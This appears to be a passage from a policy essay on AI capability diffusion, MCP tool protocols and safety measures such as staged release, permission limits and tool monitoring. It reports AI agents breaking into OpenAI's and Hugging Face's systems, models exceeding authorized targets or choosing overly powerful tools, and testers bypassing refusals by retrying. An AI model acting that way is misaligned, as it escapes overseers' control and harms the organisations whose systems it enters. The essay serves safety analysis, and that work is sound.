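| Case | One person can start | Easy to check | Nobody else must agree | Time to a large effect |
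|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving old ciphers | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Weeks |
| Matching decompilation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weeks, after years of groundwork |
| Finding software flaws | Yes | Partly | Yes | Two to three months |
| Microsoft repairing its own software | No | Partly | Mostly | A few months |
| Open-source projects repairing reported flaws | No | Partly | No | Most still waiting in November |
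| Exploiting flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Growth mostly slower than for discovery |
| Reorganising a company's work | No | Seldom | No | Probably years |

The comparisons within computer security are the most informative, because the models and the type of work are similar. In open-source projects, where an outsider's discovery has to wait for a maintainer, finding flaws sped up much more than repairing them. Microsoft repaired its own flaws quickly even though no employee could do so alone. This suggests that needing outsiders' agreement causes more delay than needing several people within the same organisation. Microsoft also has far more money than most open-source projects, which could explain part of the difference.

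Exploitation is the clearest problem for the hypothesis, because it meets all three conditions yet by most counts grew more slowly than discovery. The hypothesis probably needs a fourth condition, that many people want the result and can get a model to help them. Thousands of hobbyists wanted to see old games rebuilt, but far fewer people want to break into computers, and the developers of the best models try to stop them.

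The material was also ready in all the fast cases, which the three conditions don't cover. The ciphers were online, the volunteers had half-finished games, and the source code was public. A model that reads old letters well can't do much with an archive that nobody has scanned.

The evidence for the hypothesis is weak because the cases in the table are the same ones that suggested it. Journalists also rarely report when a new model changes nothing, so there may be many hobbies that meet every condition and barely changed. A fairer test would predict effects before the next capability jump. If the hypothesis is right, a model that is much better at making programs run faster should have visible effects within weeks, since one programmer can measure the gain and keep the change. A similar improvement in planning hospital rotas should take far longer to have effects, because nurses, managers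 and often a union must first accept the new rota.

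## What a shorter delay means for safety

The safety worry is that standard connections shorten the time society has to prepare between a new AI ability and its wide use, leaving people less time to find and correct harm. This argument is fairly strong for accidents in ordinary work, because a new model can start acting in thousands of offices before anyone knows its typical mistakes. It is weaker for deliberate attacks, where the time to prepare depends mostly on how soon attackers can get a comparable model.

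### How people use the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time to prepare for a dangerous ability an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly see the ability coming in the leading models, and ends when models that have it are widely available. Every buffer ends eventually, because a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

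Toner thinks trying to keep such abilities from criminals forever would fail, and would require more and more intrusive controls. She wants governments to use each buffer to prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security. Governments can also lengthen a buffer by delaying wide release or forecasting abilities earlier.

Preparation can reduce harm at several stages of an attack. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, so fewer attacks happen. It can train staff and limit who can open sensitive files, so fewer attacks succeed. It can also keep false documents among the real ones, so a successful theft does less damage.

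People need time to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check that it works. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can do this. Some of the information institutions need comes only from watching people use a model. They would learn little about how it fails in an office during a year in which nobody used it, so slow adoption is more useful than a delayed start. This is a good reason for staged release, which Bernardi and colleagues recommend.

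The journalist Derek Thompson doubts that preparation is enough and thinks AI's dangers may justify government limits on what companies release. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that such limits would gain only a few months and become more burdensome with each advance. They admit that the US government has done little of the preparation they favour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

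### Which part of the time a protocol shortens

MCP has no obvious effect on how soon attackers can get a comparable model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this delay for hacking by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

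The simulated networks had no active defenders. Neither open-weight model that AISI tested came close enough to Claude Mythos Preview to show how long open-weight models will take to match that jump. Still, a few months is short compared with the years that open-source projects may need to work through the flaws Anthropic has reported.

A protocol can shorten the time people need once they have the model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, whereas defenders usually do. Suppose attackers get a comparable model G months after defenders and need another A months to use it, while defenders need D months to protect themselves. The defenders are then exposed for this many months, or not at all if the result is negative:

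exposed time = D − (G + A)

If G is five months, A is one and D is eight, the defenders are exposed for two months. If standard connections save each side half a month, the exposure stays at two months. If they save the defenders a month and the attackers nothing, because capable attackers can write their own connections, the exposure falls to one month. Faster integration could therefore make attacks less dangerous.

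Toner mentions that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. A new tool could be such a technique, and MCP would let its author publish it once and have it work in every application that follows the protocol.

A new model can cause accidents even if attackers never get it. People discover many of its mistakes by using it, and the harm they suffer before they discover them depends on how many places the model is acting in. Standard connections increase that number.

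### Testing with tools that don't exist yet

A developer can test a model only with tools that exist before its release. MCP's official registry was growing by about 195 servers a day in summer 2026. At that rate, a model would have about 11,700 more servers available 60 days after its release.

Existing tools also change. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed 515 servers through their published versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%. To measure the effect, they used a language model to make similar changes to 123 servers and tested 12 models on 201 tasks. In one example, a tool for finding train tickets gained a field for the minimum price. GPT-5.4 scored 13.7% lower on the changed servers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.4% lower. Newer models may be less affected, but a score measured before release can overstate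 how well a model performs once its tools have changed.

The problem is less severe than the figure of 11,700 suggests, because many registered servers don't work and many others repeat what existing ones do. A tester can also cover kinds of tools instead of individual tools. An agent with 120 tools has 280,840 possible groups of three, far too many to test. Stein sorted tools into 11 kinds, such as tools that run code or make phone calls, and these form just 165 groups of three. A test that includes a browser and a command line also covers much of what later tools could do.

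Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. In 2026 a group of AI agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and then into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that the agents combined previously unknown software flaws with leaked login details, and he doesn't mention any new tool. He also writes that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability.

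OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test is useful, but OpenAI only knew to build it after the break-in.

### The same mistake in many places

Suppose 1,000 offices use the same scheduling model, and each office has a 1% chance on any day that the model cancels the wrong meetings. If the failures are independent, about ten offices are affected each day. If they all happen together, most days have no failures, but about once in 100 days all 1,000 offices are affected at once. The average number of failures is the same, but the second pattern is much harder to clean up.

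Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents got the same forecasting questions wrong. Two agents running the same model had an error correlation of 0.68, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. The usual formula converts a correlation r among n agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

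effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten agents with r = 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a million would be worth only about 1.5. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten different models would be worth about 2.2.

Using several companies' models may help even less as models improve. In experiments with AI agents in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that errors were more strongly correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. Shared errors also make agents less useful for checking each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots. The market experiments involved forecasts and trades, so the correlations may differ for agents that send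 emails or edit records.

The old model also made the same mistakes in many places at once, but people had learned to expect them. A new release can replace them with unfamiliar ones in many of those places within days. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), three companies supply about 80% of the market for these models. In 2025 one of them, OpenAI, made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A bad update to a model that can take actions through tools could do a lot of harm in a week, and such tools are getting much more use. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that by August 2026, MCP calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level.

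Shared mistakes make small trials more informative. If every copy of a model fails in the same situation, a trial in 50 offices can reveal a problem that would have affected all 1,000. But the situation has to come up during the trial, so a trial in May would probably miss a mistake in the year-end accounts.

### Permissions that the old model never used

Many accounts can do far more than their owners need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Another study found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than necessary. Excess permissions persist because people rarely use them and so have little reason to notice them. MCP servers can add to the problem. *MCP-38* (2026) describes how they request more access as they gain features but keep it when developers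 remove those features.

If the old scheduling model only ever moved meetings, nobody may have noticed that its account could also delete the company's files. A stronger model might discover this while trying to finish a difficult task. Agents often use more access than they need. Across 544 test scenarios, six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

A stronger model can also be more careful. OpenAI compared models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harmful or unauthorized outcomes in 22.0% of cases, and Astra did so in 2.4%. A model's good behaviour helps less when an attacker is directing it, and Brockman expects AI to make "forgotten permissions" easier to find and exploit. The danger from old permissions therefore depends a lot on who controls the new model.

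### What helps defenders

Defenders get the new models too, often before attackers do. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* adds that defenders can give an agent direct access to their own code, which outsiders usually can't. Brockman asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, partly by changing settings in his browser. OpenAI sells this kind of service. Few organisations can approve changes as quickly as one person with a simple website, and the agent needed access that would let it do serious damage if it were hijacked.

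Kapoor and Narayanan point to earlier tools that search for software flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them for free, yet they have been used mainly for defence. The early internet is a less comforting precedent, because teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies may be similarly vulnerable to attacks that use AI until their own defences improve.

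A common interface can also be easier to monitor than many private ones. A company can send all its agents' MCP calls through one system that records them and blocks the dangerous ones. Monitoring the whole public supply of tools is harder. Kraishan examined 72,606 version records in the official registry and found that none listed a server's tools. An observer has to find that information elsewhere, perhaps by connecting to each server. *Exposed by Design* found that many public servers disappear within days. An agent that uses a command line may leave no MCP record.

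A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Withdrawal stops further mistakes but doesn't reverse earlier ones. The developer can also monitor the model while it is in use, although OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Measures for when the model changes

Developers could **test with realistic tools** before release, including the harness that customers will use, which can greatly affect the results. When OpenAI added an automatic review of each model's actions, the rate of bad outcomes in the computer-use test fell from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. Each extra week of testing would delay harmless uses as well as harmful ones. The main objection is that no test can include every tool and situation the model will encounter. OpenAI already does some testing of this kind, and Anthropic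 has promised the US government earlier access to some models.

A company could also **let a new model read before it acts**. Brockman similarly advises security teams to start with read-only access and widen it as they gain confidence. During the trial, the model could propose changes for a person to approve. If it proposes n changes without a mistake, and the cases are independent and typical, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 proposals. An assistant that makes 120 changes a day would reach 300 in less than three days.

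That is a small delay for a lot of information about common mistakes. Ruling out a mistake that happens once in 10,000 changes would take about 30,000 proposals, or 250 days, so the method is much less useful for rare disasters. Somebody also has to check the proposals carefully. Reading isn't always safe, because a model that reads private files may reveal them in its answers, and most of the tools that Afsar sampled had no label showing whether they only read data.

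Applications could ask users to renew their consent after a major upgrade. This would interrupt users again, and the main objection is that most of them know too little about the new model to make a better decision than before. The request would be more useful if it listed the permissions the assistant hadn't used for months and removed them unless the user objected. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that MCP itself can't enforce such a request. The closest example in use is OpenAI's decision to keep Astra off in business workspaces until an administrator enabled it.

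Someone also has to decide which upgrades are major. A company that doesn't want to alarm its customers has a reason to call every upgrade minor. A rule could instead depend on the developer's own risk rating, such as the "critical" cybersecurity level that Astra reached.

Another option is to **tell servers which model is calling**, which MCP and A2A don't require. Services could then restrict unfamiliar models. This would somewhat reduce privacy and competition, since companies would reveal their suppliers and a service could favour one developer's models. The main objection is that a company running an application could misreport which model it uses. The developer of a hosted model could prevent this by signing each request cryptographically, but the protocols would need a standard way to carry and check the signature.

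### Monitoring public tools

Stein proposes that governments monitor public tools to see what agents may soon be able to do. This is relatively cheap because the data is already public. New kinds of tools may also appear in that data early, as calendar tools did.

Stein's main example is payments. A language model read the descriptions of public MCP servers and rated how independently each one could pay:

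| Rating | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Show invoices or past payments |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example in cryptocurrency |

The ratings matter because a thousand new servers that can send money would be more worrying than a thousand that create payment links. Stein found growth in tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency. The monitoring was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, and AISI is still working on it with the Bank of England. Officials who see such a trend can interview companies and ask for data on actual use.

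Stein also suggests measuring agents' share of all transactions, whether their payments cluster in particular markets or at particular times, and how similar their actions are. These figures could provide warning of something like a bank run, in which many agents withdraw money at once. They could also show whether agents' behaviour changed after a major model release, provided the authorities knew when each large application had switched to the new model.

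The main objection is that the data leaves out companies' private tools and lists a browser that can pay a bill on any bank's website only as a browser. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start building their own tools as needed. Until then, it could help developers choose which kinds of tools to include in their tests.

### Measures that fail for open-weight models

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examines which safety measures depend on the developer's control. It comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.2. The table applies the same reasoning to the measures above.

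| Measure | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Works, but users can alter the model afterwards |
| Monitoring by the developer | Fails for private copies |
| Withdrawing the model | Fails |
| Reading before acting | Works only if whoever runs the model chooses it |
| Renewed consent | Works only if the application asks for it |
| Telling servers which model is calling | Unreliable, because no developer can vouch for a private copy |
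| Monitoring public tools | Works as well as for hosted models |

Because a developer can't undo the release, Tse and colleagues want stricter limits on dangerous abilities before a model is published. Even a careful test covers only the original version. People can remove its safeguards, and further training on harmless data can accidentally weaken them. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only the users who install it.

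Built-in refusals offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Cost may not stop many people either. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developer's advertised prices and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to require substantial computing and expertise.

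The most dependable controls are therefore the ones set by the services that agents connect to. A bank, for example, can cap transfers, delay payments to new recipients and require a person to confirm large payments, whether the request comes from a hosted model, a private copy of a model or a human thief.
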